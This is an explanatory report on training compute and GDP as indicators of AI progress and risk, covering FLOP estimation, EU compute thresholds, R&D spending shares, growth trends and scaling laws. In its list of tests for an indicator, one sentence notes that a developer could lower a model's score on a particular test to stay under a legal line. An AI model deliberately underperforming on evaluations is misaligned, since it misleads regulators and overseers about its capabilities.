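# Training compute and GDP as indicators of advanced AI progress and its risks

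## What an indicator of AI progress has to do

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, and gross world product (GWP) is the equivalent for the whole world. Forecasters have used training compute and these measures of output to judge how far AI has progressed and how soon it might upend the economy or escape human control. Lawmakers have also written training compute into rules for AI models. All of these measures are proxies for things that are hard to measure directly.

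An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computing that adjusts them to fit a body of data. This computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

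Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Many forecasters define this as AI able to raise world economic growth about tenfold. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) objects to that definition and argues that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this to be a drawn-out period.

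### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists have sorted indicators by their timing since the 1930s. The Conference Board, the private research group that took over the official US indexes in 1995, describes the standard classes in its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001). Leading indicators tend to turn before the economy does, coincident ones turn with it, and lagging ones turn afterwards.

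New building permits are a leading indicator of the wider economy, and they are among the ten components of The Conference Board's *US Leading Indicators* (2025). A builder needs a permit before breaking ground, so when builders lose confidence, the number of new permits drops while crews are still finishing last year's houses. Construction also tends to move before most other production, according to LibreTexts' *Leading Coincident and Lagging Economic Indicators*. Output and employment are coincident indicators. They fall when the recession arrives and, in practice, define it. The average duration of unemployment is a lagging indicator, because many people who lost their jobs in the slump are still looking for work well after output has recovered.

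Even a good leading indicator is only a rough guide. The Conference Board found that its composite leading index turned down eight to twenty months before a recession. A popular rule of thumb treats three monthly falls in a row as a recession warning. Between 1959 and 1999, that rule gave four warnings that the Conference Board counts as false, in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. Waiting for a fourth monthly fall eliminated two of the false warnings, but the stricter rule warned of only three of the six recessions.

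Those economists had six recessions to check against, but there are no past arrivals of transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters therefore have to judge an AI indicator by how well it predicts nearer and smaller targets, such as next year's test scores.

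Whether an indicator leads or lags also depends on what it is compared with. GDP moves with the business cycle, although statisticians publish it quarterly and the Conference Board's handbook rules out every quarterly series as too slow. GDP lags AI progress, because an AI system has to exist, and firms have to use it on a large scale, before it can affect GDP.

### Capability, use and danger

People who ask how far AI has come may mean what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or how much danger they create. Each of these can change without the others, and arguments about indicators go wrong when one side is thinking about capability and the other about the economy.

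Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their RAND report (language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked it). They separate demonstrating a capability, deploying it and transforming society, and note that the three may come at different times. Even capability alone is hard to define. In a survey of AI researchers that they discuss, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labor was 2116. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption by employers, so the 69-year gap doesn't measure how slowly AI spreads. One question asked about tasks and the other about occupations, and that difference in framing may account for much of the gap.

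Measures of AI use can rise without any model getting better. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, cites a figure that 40% of US employees report using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. The internet took around five years to spread as far as AI did in two. This share could double again if more workers started using existing models. It also doesn't distinguish between a worker who has a chatbot tidy up an email and one who hands over a week of programming.

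*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. That risk depends on a model's capabilities, but also on the number, skill and willingness of the people who might misuse it, and on how well society has prepared. A model that can find security holes in software is a bigger threat to a hospital running old systems than to a bank that patches its servers every night. So the risk from a model can rise or fall after release even if the model stays the same.

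### The chain from spending to GDP and to harm

Compute and GDP measure different points on one causal chain:

spending → chips → training compute → capability → deployment → GDP, or harm

Each arrow represents an imperfect relationship. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed budget buys more over time. A company can use its chips to train new models or to run existing ones for customers, so a growing stock of chips does not guarantee bigger training runs. Compute is linked to capability through the model's prediction error, which researchers call loss. Heim and Koessler describe compute as correlated with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect.

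A number can be a decent guide to capability and a poor guide to risk, because each imperfect link between the number and risk can weaken the correlation. Suppose each of those three correlations were 0.8, which would be high for social science. If the relations were linear and the errors at each link independent, compute would correlate with risk at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The 0.8 is invented, and nobody has measured the real values for risk.

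Between capability and deployment there is a delay. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a macroeconomic stress test of rapid AI adoption, has capability growing exponentially while adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve. In symbols, the share of automatable tasks that firms have actually automated by time t is

d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where D is the long-run ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and κ the speed of diffusion. Checking the output, settling who is liable and fitting the tool into existing systems all hold adoption back. The result depends heavily on κ. At κ = 0.5 per year, adoption takes about nine years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths; at κ = 2 it takes a little over two. With slow diffusion, then, an economy-wide statistic could sit nearly flat for years after the technical advance that will eventually move it.

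Once deployed, AI can raise GDP as firms reorganize their work around it and produce more. It can also cause harm through misuse, accidents or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Some harm could occur even before deployment, since a model could do damage inside the company that built it.

Compute therefore comes early in the causal chain. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the FLOP before they begin. GDP comes at the end of one branch and is published only after the quarter ends. How each relates to harm matters more than when it is available. Compute is one of the causes of harm, however loosely tied to it, while GDP growth is, like harm, an effect of capable AI. Each effect has its own delay, so GDP could warn of danger only if growth happened to come first.

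An upstream measure can also help explain why progress speeds up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers what to do when capabilities suddenly start to improve faster. If training or experimental compute jumped at the same time, the extra compute may explain the acceleration. If compute did not jump, AI systems may have begun to speed up AI research, which is more worrying.

### Five tests for an indicator

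The Conference Board judges a candidate series on six criteria: whether it fits the business cycle, keeps consistent timing, makes economic sense, rests on sound data, moves smoothly and is published promptly. Heim and Koessler list what makes compute useful to a regulator, including that it is hard for developers to evade and that outsiders can verify it. Together the two lists cover most of what an indicator of AI progress needs, but neither requires a known danger level.

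1. It needs a stable relation to its target. If 10²⁵ FLOP bought a mediocre chatbot one year and an expert programmer a few years later, the number would mean little without a date attached. Something like this does happen, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given level of performance requires.

2. It needs lead time, and the lead has to be long enough for someone to act. A regulator who wants safeguards in place during training needs a signal before training starts. Regularity counts as well: a warning that precedes trouble by eight months in one case and twenty in the next is awkward to plan around.

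3. Someone has to be able to measure it, cheaply and soon. Compute does well here, since a developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or its data. Risk itself does badly. Koessler and colleagues consider direct estimates of AI risk the ideal basis for decisions in theory, and still too unreliable to depend on.

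4. There should be a known danger level, a value at which people have good reason to be alarmed. Other industries have these. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Nothing comparable exists for compute. The EU drew its line at 10²⁵ operations and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, drew one at 10²⁶, with lighter duties attached. For GDP, a tenfold rise in growth would mark a transformed economy, which is a different matter from a dangerous one.

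5. It has to hold up when methods or incentives change. New techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, by the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Incentives are a separate problem. A developer who wants to stay under a legal line could lower a model's score on one particular test without making the model much weaker, whereas cutting compute, with the same algorithms, costs real capability. Tests also wear out: leading benchmarks often hit their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and researchers then need harder ones.

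These requirements conflict. Heim and Koessler observe that the metrics most closely related to risk are usually the hardest to measure, so they propose attaching light duties to crude metrics and heavy duties to precise ones. The Conference Board never found a single series that passed all of its checks, so it combines ten series into an index.

### Who uses which measure

Forecasters use training compute to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, extends an earlier compute-based framework called Bio Anchors to estimate how quickly AI would go from hugely useful to able to do essentially all cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues count it among the models that shape expectations in research, industry and government. Regulators use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. In the EU, the provider of a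 model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the law but kept these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Several leading AI companies rely on capability tests to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Forecasters use GDP growth mainly to define when transformative AI has arrived and how abrupt the change was. Sarma and colleagues would use economic evidence more modestly. They argue that governments can adjust workforce policy once they observe displaced workers or rising productivity, but that safety measures should depend on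 what the systems can do. The EU's AI Office already considers more than compute. In November 2026 it presented a review of technological developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

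## What "training compute" counts and how it is estimated

The "total compute" behind an AI model can mean any of four quantities. "Training compute" usually means the narrowest, the number of operations in the final training run that produces the released model. That run includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, and post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems.

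Developers also use a great deal of compute on research before the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) include experiments at various scales, tests of new ideas, synthetic data (training material that another model generates) and models that the company never releases. R&D compute is all of this plus the final run. They published the study at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database of AI models supplies many of the public figures on training compute.

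The compute stock is the capacity of the chips that a company or the world has in use. Analysts measure it in operations per second and usually express it in "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one as the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (median, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million). OpenAI rents nearly all of them from cloud companies.

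Running at 40% of their rated speed, OpenAI's chips could in principle have repeated the whole training of GPT-4, its 2023 model, in a little over four hours. In practice, the chips are spread across many data centers and do many jobs at once. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference (running finished models for customers) and the other half to R&D. Adding inference to R&D gives the broadest of the four totals, which reflects how many people use a company's products much more than it reflects the development of any one model.

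### Counting the operations

There are two standard ways to estimate a training run's compute, one of which requires only the size of the model and the amount of training data.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter is a weight on a connection in the network. To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token.

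Training also needs a backward pass, to work out how each parameter should change so that the next prediction is less wrong. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the computer has to trace the error back both to every weight and to every signal that the weight acted on. So each token costs 2N + 4N, and the whole run costs

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of tokens the model trains on. If the model goes through the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

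Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good model to try this on because Meta published the numbers. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Inference compute can be estimated the same way. Running the model takes only the forward pass, which uses 2N operations per token, so total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens.

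The factor of six is an approximation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills in its database, works through the example of the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design nearly all language models now follow. Counting operations layer by layer gives about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula, applied to the model's 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸, which is about a third too high. Most of the excess comes from the 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into lists of numbers, because looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Without them the short formula gives 6.7 × 10¹⁸. These tables are a far smaller share of much larger models, so the error mostly disappears.

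The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. For these, N should include only the parameters active for a given token. An analyst who knows only the advertised total will overestimate the compute, perhaps by several times.

### Counting the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

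Utilization is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical figure for large training runs at 30 to 50%. Its worked example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L took roughly as much work as one V100 chip, an older Nvidia design, could do in 2,500 days. The V100 is rated at 125 trillion operations per second, so at 30% utilization the total comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

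For Llama 3.1 405B, the two methods use different inputs and agree to within about 15%, which is very good by the standards of this field. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 time. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that was then usual for training. The hardware method gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization, and 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ at 30–50%. The operation count of 3.8 × 10²⁵ falls inside that range and corresponds to a utilization of about 35%.

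Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method nearly always requires guessing the utilization. Not knowing the numerical precision used in training can be an even bigger problem. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported training for one week on one V100 but didn't report the precision, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

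Epoch AI also doesn't adjust FLOP counts for numerical precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 could double its reported training compute using the same chips for the same time. The model would probably improve, but not necessarily by as much as it would from doubling the compute at 16-bit precision.

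### When the developer publishes neither

Outsiders don't know the parameter count, the number of tokens or the chip-hours for many of the best-known models. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. The final estimate is the median across all the tests.

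Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and then estimating their compute. The method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about a third too low, and 4.6 times the true value for DeepSeek-V2. The average error was a factor of 2.2.

The method also overestimates the compute used to train newer models, because better algorithms let them reach the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI chose not to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also chose not to use it for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores come partly from working through a problem at length before answering.

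These estimates are calculated from test scores, so they can't be used as evidence that compute predicts those scores. Epoch AI marks them in its database and tells researchers to exclude them from any such analysis. If they are left in, part of the correlation between capability and training compute will come from the estimation method.

Each entry in the database is graded for precision. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For "likely" the factor is 10, and for "speculative" it is 31, so the top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right to within a factor of 10, GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from well below the EU's threshold to twice the 10²⁶ in the revoked US order. The guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because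 it depends on secondhand reports about the hardware, but the institute's list of large models grades it "likely."

That mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Only nine have the top grade, and none of those are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included Google's video generator Veo 2, for example, because people preferred its output to that of a Meta model just under the threshold, and because Google has plenty of chips. Another 22 models might belong on the list, but there was too little evidence to tell.

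### Where a run begins and ends

Both formulas depend on agreement about what counts as part of the training run. Agreeing was fairly easy when training meant one long pass through a body of text, but three newer practices have made it harder.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Producing the attempts may take most of the compute. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a problem and trains on the best one. Writing the ten answers takes about 20N FLOP per token of answer length, and training on the best one takes 6N. Applying the formula only to the tokens the model trained on would miss about three-quarters of the compute.

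This difficulty predates language models. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the Go programs that Google DeepMind built in the 2010s, used most of their training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI excluded both when it estimated that the training compute of the largest models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Including them lowered the best-fit estimate to 3.3.

Synthetic data causes a similar problem, because a developer may generate it months before the final run and use it for several models. Denain and Wu count it as R&D rather than as part of the final run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which may belong to another developer. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of extracting more than 13 million exchanges for distillation from Claude, whose answers were generated on Anthropic's chips.

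A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens, and a student model with 8 billion parameters trains on them.

| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² |
| The same, plus writing the trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The largest total for this student is about 800 times the smallest. All three totals are correct, but they have different uses. The smallest is the compute a competitor would need to copy the student with the data already in hand. A historian would use the largest, which includes all the compute it took to produce the student. Epoch AI counts the training of an earlier model if the new one is built directly on top of it, and records later fine-tuning separately. Lawmakers have also had to decide which compute to count.

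### How much of R&D goes into final runs

The distinction would hardly matter if final runs took up nearly all R&D compute. Denain and Wu tested this in March 2026 on the three companies for which they could find figures. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong that January. For OpenAI, they reused an Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

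| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the researchers took the models that each released in a window shifted one quarter later than the spending, since a company pays for a model some months before anyone sees it. They estimated the FLOP of each final run and then turned the hardware formula around to get a price:

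cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, for example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.2 million on the chips Denain and Wu assumed. They didn't know the true utilization or price, so they used ranges of 15 to 35% for pre-training utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the price, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from around those ranges.

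The MiniMax figure is the least certain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. The Z.ai share may be too high, because the company's R&D figure leaves out hardware it owns and so may understate the total.

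These figures are also shares of spending, and final runs' shares of FLOP are probably larger. Chips sit idle when experiments crash or are held up by other experiments, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy. If final runs reached 40% utilization and everything else 20%, then 10% of the spending would buy about 18% of the FLOP. Final runs would still account for a minority of the FLOP, and only an implausibly large gap in utilization would make them the majority at OpenAI.

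Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier need less experimentation because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The study does show that the figure used in most databases and laws leaves out most of what these companies spent on R&D compute, and that this omitted spending can grow without changing the figure.

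### How fast training compute has grown

With data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010. Language models started small and grew much faster at first, averaging about 9.5 times a year from 2017. Around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind, and their growth slowed to about 5 times a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI summarized these trends as growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

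As a check, the researchers started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and projected fourfold growth per year. This gave 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵, it gave 4 × 10²⁵. The projections are close to the estimates, but the growth rate came from data that included those two models. With data only from before GPT-3, the rate could have been anywhere from about threefold to sevenfold per year, and the projection would have been much less precise.

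In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard also put the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The trend line through the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

Epoch AI also broke down the growth in training compute since 2018. The number of chips in a run rose by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to only 3.6 a year, less than the 4.2 that the same researchers measured directly, because developers often report one of the three and not the others. Among models with all three on record, the product is 4.3. Utilization may also have improved by about 10% a year, but figures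 were available for only 22 models.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate for training compute. Longer training runs make up some of the difference. The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips, though Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at only 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. Neither the length of runs nor the companies' share of chips can grow forever, which matters when extending the training compute trend into the 2030s.

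### The largest known run, and why so little is known

Epoch AI's summary of key findings lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest in late September 2026, but its entry on the largest data center was out of date by then, so the Grok 4 entry may have been too.

Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (October 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives a larger estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than fifty million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018. The article describes its figures as estimates because the large AI companies give no details of their training.

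OpenAI's statements about the hardware are consistent with this. Its president, Greg Brockman, called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That many H100s at 40% utilization would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra's Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, so they would need about four months. But OpenAI hasn't published the length of the run, and a two-month run would halve the total.

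Other estimates of this size are even rougher. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that Anthropic used 300 megawatts of chips for the training run for three months at 40% utilization.

If the Astra figure is about right, the record has recently grown more slowly than the fivefold trend. Grok 3 had already reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ in early 2025, so the record roughly doubled in a year and a half, when the trend would have raised it more than tenfold. The training compute of OpenAI's own models grew about threefold a year between GPT-4 and Astra. These comparisons don't refute a trend fitted to many models, because each uses only two and a larger run may have gone unreported. But a shortage of chips could plausibly explain a slowdown. Transformer's *Where have the really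 big AI models gone?* describes companies that did not have enough chips to scale up pre-training and also run their experiments and serve their customers. That may be why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Developers used to publish much more. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and the amount of text it was trained on. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Disclosure can help competitors because, as Denain and Wu found, most R&D spending goes on finding out what works. A rival who learns what works, including the ratio of parameters to data, can avoid much of that expense. Meta had less reason to withhold the size of Llama 3.1, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters.

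Companies have meanwhile become more open about their total compute. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending on R&D compute because they were selling shares, and Denain and Wu expect more such figures if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also sell shares. Investors have more use for a company's total spending on computing than for the FLOP count of a particular model.

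## Why more training compute should mean more capable AI

Forecasters have more reason than investors to want the FLOP count of a single model. *AI and Compute*, published in 2018, made the case early. OpenAI attributed AI progress to better algorithms, more data and more compute, and noted that only compute was easy to quantify. It measured the compute used to train a single model because it expected this number to track the power of the best models more closely than chip speed or data center size would.

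OpenAI found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It was doubling every 3.4 months, whereas from 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would end soon. Growth has since slowed from about tenfold a year to the four- or fivefold that Epoch AI measured.

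OpenAI's chart couldn't show that compute causes progress, because the company had picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. An appendix listed notable results that used little compute. One was the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), while Google's earlier translation system had needed nearly 900 times as much. Someone tracking only the largest training runs of 2017 would have missed the Transformer.

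OpenAI claimed only that, within many existing fields, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. An argument for compute as a leading indicator needs three premises: that more compute lowers a model's prediction error if a developer uses it well, that lower error means better performance on tasks, and that people can see or plan the compute before the capability exists.

### From compute to prediction error

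A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, but real text isn't that predictable.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

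L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from the limited amount of training text.

Some of the constants Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of the dots in one of the original charts and got a different fit. The original confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early.

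The error had practical consequences. The faulty constants imply that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected ones imply about 20. Twenty also agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann's team had tried, and with how it trained Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter demonstration model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the original advice robust as well. With the corrected constants, the formula is

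L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

With ten times the compute, Chinchilla's developers could have made both the model (N) and its training text (D) √10, or about 3.16, times larger, because training compute is about 6 × N × D.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
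| Unavoidable error | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Error from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Error from limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

Spending ten times as much lowers the loss by only 0.053, or 2.7%, because most of the loss is unavoidable. The avoidable part falls by about a third. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no model could exceed 16.2%. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.035, since each one removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss.

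If developers put a single increase in compute entirely into a larger model and kept the same training text, they would still get 85% of the improvement they would get from dividing it well between model size and text. They couldn't keep doing that, because no model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would get its loss below 1.89, however large it was.

The direction of this result is much more reliable than the exact numbers. Chinchilla is already more than four times the size of the largest model in the 400-run experiment, so the example extrapolates beyond the data. Hoffmann's own constants would give a fall of 0.067, about a quarter more. A developer with cleaner text or a better design would also get different constants.

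### From prediction error to test scores

Nobody can tell from a 2.7% fall in loss whether a model has learned to write working code. Researchers have usually made the connection in two steps, by predicting loss from compute and then test scores from loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried going straight from compute to scores. They did 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted

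−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α differ from test to test. On multiple-choice tests they first corrected Q for guessing.

A curve fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Predicting scores directly from compute extrapolated better than predicting loss first and then scores from loss, because the two-step method adds the errors of both steps.

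This is good evidence for the premise over a small range of compute. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 6.7 is about 14 months of growth, and the largest of these runs used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Krajewski and colleagues recount a well-known prediction over a wider range, in which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, from runs that used as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale, even though the overall trend was smooth.

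### Abilities that appear suddenly

Krajewski and colleagues left every run that scored within 5 points of chance out of their curve fit, because scores that low were too noisy. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves open whether anyone could predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

Researchers disagree about how often abilities really appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that apparent jumps can be artifacts of how a test is scored. For example, if a test gives credit for a ten-step problem only when all ten steps are right, then as a model's reliability on each step rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. Measuring the individual steps would show steady improvement. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some jumps are real and happen when a model's loss falls below a certain threshold.

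If the jumps come from scoring, a finer test would give early warning by revealing the ability while it was still weak. If they come from thresholds in the loss, a forecaster could predict the next model's loss quite well and still not know which new abilities it would have.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above this level, scores rose by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The flat stretch below it was partly an artifact, because weak models that misunderstood the question format scored worse than chance. Mistral 7B, for example, got 14%, when guessing would have got it about 25%. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems,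 but with much more scatter.

### The best score that compute can buy

Averages like these mix well-made models with badly made ones. A forecaster who worries about danger may care more about the best result likely from a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects results for about 7,000 models, nearly all with downloadable weights, and estimates the score that only the top 2% would exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 54% on MATH Level 5.

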